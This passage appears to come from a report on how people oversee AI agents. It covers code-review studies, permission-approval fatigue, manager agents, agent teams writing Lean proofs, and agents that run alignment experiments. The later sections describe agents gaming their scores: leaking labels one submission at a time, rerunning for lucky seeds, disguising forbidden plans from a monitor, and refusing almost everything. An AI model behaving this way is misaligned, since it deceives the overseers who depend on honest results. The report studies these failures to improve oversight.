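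The fieldwork is good evidence of how such failures happen, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. These scientists were evaluating agents, so finding a faulty method was part of their job. A scientist who only wanted the fly result would have had less reason to look for one. They also examined the runs only after the agents had finished. The leg plot therefore shows what a useful monitoring check might look like, but not whether a busy person would use it in time.

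### Defects that pass the tests

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Agent-written code was hard to review, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

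In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

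Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The 39% rate is close to the pessimistic assumption in the earlier cost example.

Skill in the subject helped. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds in research, a statistician who has never used an agent would review a statistical result better than an experienced agent user who doesn't know statistics.

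A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Someone reading 20 worker reports could become less careful in the same way after a few good ones.

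Feedback may have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the rise, since the study had no comparison group without feedback. An organisation could give its reviewers similar feedback by planting errors in reports and telling them afterwards which ones they missed.

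Activity was a poor sign of careful review. Participants were not typing for 62% of their time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer when they fixed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but part of the difference may be the time spent on the repair. An audit trail that counts clicks and comments would therefore show little about how well someone reviewed the work.

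### Clearer displays raised confidence

A better summary is an obvious remedy for a raw record that is too long. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and shows the user a written trace of its steps with screenshots.

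In the first study, participants used the existing display while running several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different questions, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often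 wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A manager's final report usually gives this kind of overview, a sensible-looking sequence of steps without details of how each was done.

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with links into the full trace and tested this new display against the existing one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

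| Measure | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants didn't catch more errors with the new display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants who no longer rejected right answers. Participants caught errors somewhat faster, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With so few people, the test could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, and the gain in speed could be chance. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is slightly stronger, though the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

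One likely cause is that the display repeated the agent's claims about its work without checking them. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, and if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A "verified" label from a manager agent on a worker agent's result could mislead a reader in the same way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed steps leaves out.

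Participants could use a browser to work out the answers themselves, and many did. This may have narrowed the gap between the displays, because the display mattered less to anyone who redid the task. It also makes 13 out of 24 a weaker result, since in real research a person usually can't repeat the work in five minutes.

### Approving one action at a time

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, and a perfect reviewer might approve 99%, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because people may reject a plan that contains no error if they want something different. Still, users evidently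 consider the plans, which fits the earlier argument for putting a checkpoint at the planning stage.

A controlled test gives better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Those who met it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people might be more careful with their own data.

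Anthropic also tested an automated monitor on the same commands, and it blocked 89% of them. Adding human review would have raised this only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed. They refused 5% of the commands the monitor allowed and 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that people and the monitor tend to miss the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the monitor the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

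*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of damaged files, found that permission requests show a command but not its effects on files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task called for. When a user refused a request, the agent often looked for another way to do the same thing, so a refusal may block one command without stopping the action the user objected to.

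As people gain experience with agents, they become less likely to approve each step. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. This share rises steadily with use. Interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to a copy of the study in The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Interruptions probably increase partly because a user who no longer approves each action can only object by interrupting. The figures don't show whether these users interrupt at the right moments.

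*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied how carefully people read results separately from how carefully they handle permissions. Researchers know little about whether the two go together, so a person who is careful with results can't be assumed to be careful with permissions.

If each of the 20 workers in the earlier project made 50 requests, the person in charge would get 1,000. At the refusal rates in Anthropic's test, that person would be a weak safeguard well before the last request. If the workers asked only about a few irreversible actions and described what each would change, the person could give each request more attention.

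### Several agents at once

All the error rates measured so far come from people reviewing a single agent's work. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied developers who run several agents side by side and manage each one directly. The 14 developers interviewed most commonly ran three sessions at a time. They forgot what they had told each agent, and sometimes found that one had been waiting for an answer.

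Reading speed alone makes oversight hard. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5. One agent can therefore write six to nine times faster than a person reads, and 20 agents writing continuously would together write well over a hundred times faster.

The researchers built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a log for each agent and shows on a dashboard which agents are working, finished or waiting. Sixteen developers completed one set of six coding tasks with it and a similar set without it. With the tool they finished 5.7 tasks on average instead of 4.2, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. At their busiest they ran 3.3 agents at once instead of 2.3. Their ratings for noticing when an agent had finished or needed help rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7.

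Participants' sense of control rose from 3.9 to 4.3, and their ratings of how well their interventions redirected the agents rose from 3.9 to 4.1, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study didn't require participants to review the code, so it can't show whether they would have found more errors. A dashboard like the one in the study makes it easy to see that an agent is stuck, but an agent that had finished the wrong analysis would appear as complete.

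There is less evidence from research agents. Long and colleagues cite a six-week deployment of three research agents running at once, where parallel work added to the burden of oversight. Users couldn't manage the amount of information, so the researchers sorted the agents' traces into categories. The report describes workload, but not how often people caught errors. Such reports often come from a system's developers, who know where it tends to fail, so other scientists would probably find oversight harder.

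### Supervising the manager instead

Zhou (2025) argues in *OrchVis* that people shouldn't manage many agents directly. Zhou draws on robot swarm research, which found that the effort of coordinating *k* separate groups grows at least in proportion to *k*. A manager agent can take over that coordination, so the person deals with one agent and a short list of goals.

OrchVis is a design for overseeing a manager agent that directs worker agents. The manager turns a request, such as planning a trip to San Francisco, into a tree of goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary, and the person edits the goals before work begins. The manager then assigns the goals to workers. A verifier checks each result against conditions that a computer can test, such as a ticket costing less than $400. If two goals conflict, perhaps because a flight leaves before an evening show ends, the system pauses only the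 affected work and suggests possible fixes to the person. The assignments and workers' steps stay hidden unless the person opens them.

The swarm result is about giving orders, and checking work is a different job. Suppose that checking one worker takes *a* hours, that reading the manager's report takes *b* hours, and that the person still checks a share *s* of the workers. The total effort is then

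*ka* without a manager

*b* + *ska* with a manager

If checking one worker takes an hour (*a* = 1) and reading the manager's report takes two (*b* = 2), checking all 20 workers takes 20 hours without a manager and 22 with one. Reading the report and checking a quarter of the workers takes 7 hours, and reading only the report takes 2. A manager saves the effort of coordination, but it saves checking time only if the person leaves some work unchecked. Whether that is safe depends on how well the system selects the work the person should see.

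In the fruit-fly case, if the goal was a speed difference within the accepted range, the verifier would mark it as achieved and OrchVis would keep the steps hidden. Nothing would prompt the person to open them and find that the agent had measured one fly. Requiring a separate average for every fly would catch the mistake, but somebody would have to think of that requirement beforehand, which was also the laboratory's problem with detailed instructions.

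Zhou's scoring rule can also hide a failure. For each goal, the verifier computes

*S* = (hard constraints met ÷ all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met ÷ all soft constraints)

where hard constraints are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and λ sets how much preferences count. With λ = 0.5, a plan that breaks one of five requirements but satisfies every preference scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A plan that meets every requirement and no preferences scores 1.0. The verifier separately reports whether the goal was achieved, so an overseer should look at that first and never rank results by *S* alone.

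Zhou hasn't yet tested OrchVis with users, and none of the other studies measured how many errors people catch when they oversee worker agents through a manager agent. The single-agent results give some reason for concern. Zhou expects people to examine the steps when a result looks wrong, but most of the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted didn't look wrong to reviewers.

Hiding detail by default is still reasonable, since nobody can read everything 20 workers write. But the details need to be easy to reach, and people shouldn't open them only when the manager flags something. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Any sample of worker transcripts should also include some that the manager marked as sound.

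That takes time, which the organisation has to provide. Passi and Singh warn that people who are formally in charge but lack the time or authority to act end up blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented. They recommend deciding in advance who can stop a run, make agents repeat it or reject its result. If an organisation allowed two hours for all 20 worker reports, the reviewer would have six minutes for each. Dissanayake's participants spent about that long on a single Python function when they missed its defect.

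## Reports of research runs: mathematical proofs by large agent teams

In mathematics, people can check a result without reviewing the work that led to it. If a team writes its proof in Lean, a computer can check every step, however many agents took part. In September 2026, OpenAI used such a check on a proof in which about 10,000 agents solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

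### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem was whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official description has four versions. A proof of A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, and a proof of C or D would show that it can break down.

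OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a shrinking vortex spins ever faster while the total energy stays finite. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

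OpenAI describes groups of agents that could send messages within their group. It doesn't describe a manager agent, so it is unclear whether one agent assigned the work inside the group of 10,000 or the agents organised themselves. Between groups, people did the managing. OpenAI reports that its researchers:

- decided on 1 September to try a new model on every open Millennium problem and a few others, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them
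- gave versions A and B to some groups and versions C and D to others
- added easier problems, including whether the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), can break down
- moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, and gave them the Euler solution
- switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the run
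- encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to consolidate each group's most useful insights into new prompts

The group that found the proof received some of these consolidated insights. As in a handoff between a worker and a manager, Codex may have left out something important. At worst, a bad summary would waste the agents' time, because it couldn't make a false theorem pass the final check.

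### What Lean settles

The agents sent more than eight messages a second on average. One person reading five tokens a second without a break would need over 800 years to read all their output.

A Lean proof consists of a formal statement and the steps that establish it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved, so nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem holds. Even if a false lemma misled thousands of agents during the run, the kernel would reject a final proof that relied on it. Lean can also list any unfinished steps and extra axioms, so a reviewer doesn't have to search for them.

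Formal checking is stricter than ordinary peer review. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. All the errors were minor and correctable.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The kernel establishes the statement in the Lean file, and a person has to confirm that this statement answers the original problem. In the survival formula, Lean brings *d* very close to 1 for gaps in the proof but leaves it at 0 for a wrong statement.

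Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method both AI-assisted teams built on, had already produced singularities using forces that weren't smooth, so their results didn't meet the conditions of the prize problem. If a formal statement defined "smooth" too loosely, Lean could accept a proof of something much closer to their earlier work.

Checking a theorem's formal statement takes far less reading than checking its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reviewer of the ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 can read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The reviewer also has to know the definitions behind those statements. OpenAI's file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so the statements still needed a human check.

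A proof can also pass Lean before anyone understands it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI models to prove a related result about the Euler equations. Scientific American reports that Lean confirmed the proof but its English explanation was barely readable, so the pair began working through it step by step. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a swarm of agents wrote in 11 days, is about 13 million lines long.

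Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI laboratories in an open letter on 11 September for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding. Lean deals with much of the concern about verification, but not with attribution or passing on understanding.

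A valid proof also doesn't show that the agents followed their rules. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout. Checking this would require the transcripts and access logs.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's work 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. The pair had shown, using OpenAI's models among others, that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned about from their work. He also suggested that private material from Codex might have played a role. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI began to focus on versions of the problem with an outside force after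 it heard of their progress.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says it realised only later that the rumour concerned this pair. It acknowledges that they were first to the Euler result with a force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It concedes that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products may have helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

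The two sides also disagree about how alike the proofs are. OpenAI says they differ significantly, and its Euler result needs no outside force. But Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the underlying strategy and OpenAI's agents could read much of what was online.

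The proof itself can't settle where its ideas came from, but other records might:

| How the pair's work could have influenced the run | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| Agents read their unpublished drafts | Every file and web page the agents opened |
| People steered the agents after hearing about it | Dated prompts, the number of agents on each version of the problem over time, and staff messages |
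| The model learned from their Codex sessions | The list of data used in training |

An ordinary audit trail would record what the agents read and most of how they were steered. If it showed that large groups were already working on C and D before anyone at OpenAI knew which method the pair were using, that would support OpenAI's account. A sudden shift after a detailed tip would support Buckmaster's.

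Training is harder to investigate. Removing users' identities also makes it harder to find a particular person's sessions later. Even if an examiner found the pair's drafts in the training data, that wouldn't show that the model had used them in this proof.

OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts. The prompts could help show how people steered the agents, but not what was in the training data. An independent examiner with access to all three kinds of record would be much better able to judge.

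### A manager-led team that proved too narrow a theorem

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* describes a much smaller team that did have a manager. The team aimed to translate a known theorem, and the theory it depends on, into Lean. The manager directed four kinds of worker: a scout that searched Lean's library, a proof writer, a simplifier, and one that kept the written mathematics consistent with the code. A separate AI reviewer checked proposed changes.

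The theorem concerns matrix-product states, which describe a chain of quantum particles. Each possible state *i* of a particle has a matrix *A*^*i*. For a chain of *N* particles in states *i*₁, …, *i*_*N*, the corresponding coefficient is

tr(*A*^*i*₁ *A*^*i*₂ … *A*^*i*_*N*)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two different sets of matrices, *A* and *B*, can give the same coefficients. The theorem states that, if both sets are in a standard form, this happens for every *N* exactly when some invertible matrix *X* satisfies *B*^*i* = *XA*^*i* *X*⁻¹ for every *i*.

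The manager also gave workers running in parallel separate files to edit, though the software didn't stop them from editing others. Proof writing went to the most expensive models because mistakes there would affect later work, while failed library searches were cheap to repeat.

The manager drew its lists of refuted claims from a shared memory of failed approaches and counterexamples. Later agents didn't read earlier agents' conversations, so without these notes they would have repeated the same mistakes. The notes also help an auditor, because a finished proof doesn't show which statements the team rejected.

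People reviewed the blueprint, a document of about 150 pages that states each definition and theorem in ordinary mathematics, sketches the proofs and links to the Lean code. They didn't write the code or choose how to prove anything. The main proof had about 62,000 lines of code. With help from AI reviewers, people found 10 to 30 problems in each of six rounds of review, mostly missing conditions, mismatched definitions and claims that were too general.

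The costliest mistakes were conditions that entered early and shaped later work. In the first attempt, the agents assumed both of these:

Σ *A*^*i*(*A*^*i*)† = 1 and Σ(*A*^*i*)†*A*^*i* = 1

Here † means the conjugate transpose and 1 is the identity matrix. Rescaling the matrices and changing coordinates can usually make one of these hold, but not both at once. The agents' theorem was correct, and Lean accepted it, but it covered a much smaller class of states than intended. Many later lemmas depended on the extra assumption, so the agents had to reorganise much of the work after a person pointed out the problem.

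In another case, the agents replaced a comparison at every chain length *N* with a comparison in the limit as *N* goes to infinity, which may not exist. For example, with a single possible particle state and a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, the coefficient is 1 + (−1)^*N*, which alternates between 0 and 2. The agents couldn't repair the proof until a person told them that the definition was wrong.

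These are the planning errors that the theory predicted would be hardest for a manager to catch. The workers had proved what they set out to prove, so checking their proofs further wouldn't have helped. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof, warns that "definitions are more dangerous than proofs".

The blueprint was sometimes wrong even where the Lean statement was right, because its wording had drifted over several edits. Software could confirm that every link led to existing code, but only a reader could tell whether the blueprint and the Lean statement meant the same thing. The team therefore added more checks by the AI reviewer, but its mistakes could still leave a person reading an inaccurate summary.

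The researchers say that supervision effort doesn't grow with the length of individual proofs. That is plausible because Lean checks the proofs, but the effort should still grow with the number of definitions and theorems. The reviewers also had unusual expertise. One of the researchers, J. Ignacio Cirac, co-wrote some of the papers that the agents were formalising. Someone new to the field might not have noticed that the first theorem was too narrow.

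### The 372 results of October 2026

OpenAI's next large release mostly didn't involve teams. On 6 October it published results on 372 open problems, and most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that at $100 to $1,000 per result, and give these counts as of 10 October:

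| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases only | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% of the 372 |
| Papers | 722 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Other proofs that needed repair | 14 |

In November, Quanta Magazine reported that about a third of the results were released with formal proofs. The two sources may have counted differently, or OpenAI may have added proofs in the first few days, as it had promised. Either way, more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof on 10 October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

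Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three withdrawals followed from a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Errors can therefore spread between papers much as they spread between workers, even if a single agent wrote each paper.

A larger example is the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relied on new results from two other papers in the same release, which were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 5% chance of a serious error, the proof would have a 14% chance of failing. Reviewers should start with papers that others rely on.

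Three withdrawals and 14 repairs don't give an error rate, because experts didn't have time to read all 722 papers in four days. The number of attempts also matters for the results without Lean proofs. If the model wrote wrong proofs for 3,600 of the 4,000 problems and the screening before release let 2% of them through, that alone would add 72 false results. The number of earlier failures doesn't matter for a result with a Lean proof, though it did for the best of 20 benchmark scores in the earlier example.

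People still had to check that the formal statements matched the original problems, and nobody had confirmed this by 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues. Some statements should be easy to check. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, and rules out zeros in a region where mathematicians previously couldn't. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. If each statement took an expert two hours, checking the roughly 156 with complete Lean proofs would take about eight working weeks.

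OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Outsiders can tell from the number of problems attempted how selective the release was, but for most results they can't see what the agent received or how it reached the proof. If another mathematician claimed that one of those proofs used unpublished work, the public record would be even less help than it was in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

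## Reports of research runs: agents that design and run AI experiments

Experiments have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, so teams that run them need another way to tell good results from bad. In two studies from 2026, Anthropic asked teams of agents to raise a score. The agents raised it substantially, sometimes by cheating, and each of the researchers' checks caught different problems. Neither study used a manager agent, but a team with one could use the same checks.

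### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The aim is for the stronger model to end up much better than the weaker one. People may face the same problem if they have to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

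The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and shared a forum and a code store. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so agents had to send their predictions to a separate scoring server to learn how well a method worked.

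People did part of a manager's job by choosing the problem and the measure of success and giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress. Prescribing the steps also hurt progress, because agents could no longer try a small test before committing to a full experiment.

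Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit without limit and so tune their methods to the test data. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The researchers had adjusted its settings for each task but not the method itself. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

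The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78. The study therefore includes no production test of the method that scored 0.97, and someone who read only the summary would think that the best method had failed.

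### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.
- On coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to judge.
- Agents also grouped the programs by which AI model had probably written them, and worked out which groups were more often correct.
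- Some trained a model many times with different random seeds, kept the version with the best test score and used it to train the next one.
- Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server.

The last trick works because the server returned a score for each set of predictions. If an agent changes only one prediction, the score rises if the new label is right and falls if it is wrong, so each extra submission reveals one label. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about, but with unlimited submissions they could have done it for the whole test set.

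Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries, but doesn't say how many there were or whether people or software found them. This makes it hard to know how much cheating the checks missed.

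Some of these hacks would be good practice in another project. Running a program is a sensible way to check whether it works, but here it bypassed the teacher, which the research was meant to study. A reviewer who knew only that the agent should predict correct labels might have approved this hack.

The held-out test didn't catch all the shortcuts either. It included data from other sources, such as competition problems for mathematics, but methods that exploited patterns in the original data often worked there too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets. A person could also have spotted the mathematics hack by reading the method, which never used the teacher's labels. The researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, and say that verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

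### Ten safety problems and 1,601 methods

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a larger study with more checks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard.

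The agents tried to raise a score that combined results on three to five benchmarks. A method's result on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero. They kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

For every problem, the method at the top of the leaderboard also improved scores on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests kept their gains on larger models. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from experienced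 human researchers closed 20% on average. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and reported a top-scoring one.

Each method also had to pass tests of general ability, but these were loose. The test of following instructions could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The selected methods lowered the models' scores on this test for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but a drop on all ten is good evidence that the training did some harm. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". In another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the researchers removed "reliably" from the title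 and wrote that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

### One check before each run and another afterwards

Before an agent could train a model, it had to write a short paper describing its method. The system froze this paper so that the agent couldn't change its explanation after seeing the result. A monitor agent, also running on Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied the behaviour of a frontier model or generated data with a larger model. A second monitor checked that the paper matched the code. The scoring program scored only approved methods, and an agent that edited its code had to apply for approval again.

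After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 read the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts were too long to read at once, so it rated each piece from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and the highest rating became the rating for the whole transcript. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged transcript in full. This process found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%:

- 26 resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.
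- 10 created training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- 8 tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan.

Some transcripts belong to more than one group. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The researchers excluded all 39, and none became a reported method.

The reruns show why the second check was needed. The code had already passed the first monitor and hadn't changed, so rereading it would have revealed nothing wrong. The problem was the reason for rerunning it, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

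The disguised plans are more worrying. One agent, knowing that a monitor would read its proposal, noted that a forbidden format was "exactly what the sycophancy_eval does", then planned how to defend it to the monitor as something generic. This kind of disguise is harder when the monitor reads the code as well as the description, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many disguised methods got past the first monitor.

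### Nobody reports checking the monitor

Chen and colleagues don't describe any human check of the monitors' verdicts, so the 2.4% is the share of transcripts in which Claude models found cheating, and the true share could be higher or lower. People did inspect the benchmarks before the runs, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each.

A person could have read a random sample of the other 1,562 transcripts. Even if a sample of 100 had contained no missed cases, that result would have been compatible with about 47 missed cases among the 1,562, by the sampling rule given earlier. Checking the 39 flagged transcripts would have been quicker and would have shown how many were false alarms.

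Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning. The quotations above support this, but the argument is partly circular, because cheating that never appears in the reasoning is less likely to be among the known cases. The same model also did the research, approved the code and made the final decision on flagged transcripts, so it may have had the same blind spots in all three roles.

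Anthropic warns that the argument may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues say their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", and that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring or choose only its best runs. Training that penalises a model's written reasoning, as in Google's small run, could also hide the evidence. Organisations that rely on transcript monitors should therefore repeat the test with each new model, preferably by planting some cheating that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention.

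### Each check caught different problems

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with a check missing. In one, a team could see its score on only one benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model became worse. This can happen without any cheating, because the agents were improving the only score they could see.

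Other teams tried to stop models from complying with disguised harmful requests. The easiest way for a model to do this is to refuse almost everything. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected because their models refused too much closed 95% of the gap, while the accepted methods closed 43%. In these experiments, some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. A safety score alone would have ranked the less useful models higher.

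| Check | What it found or prevented | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or unused benchmarks | Methods that worked on only one benchmark | Shortcuts that also work on the new data |
| A different task | The second-best April method failed on coding | Failures on tasks that nobody tried |
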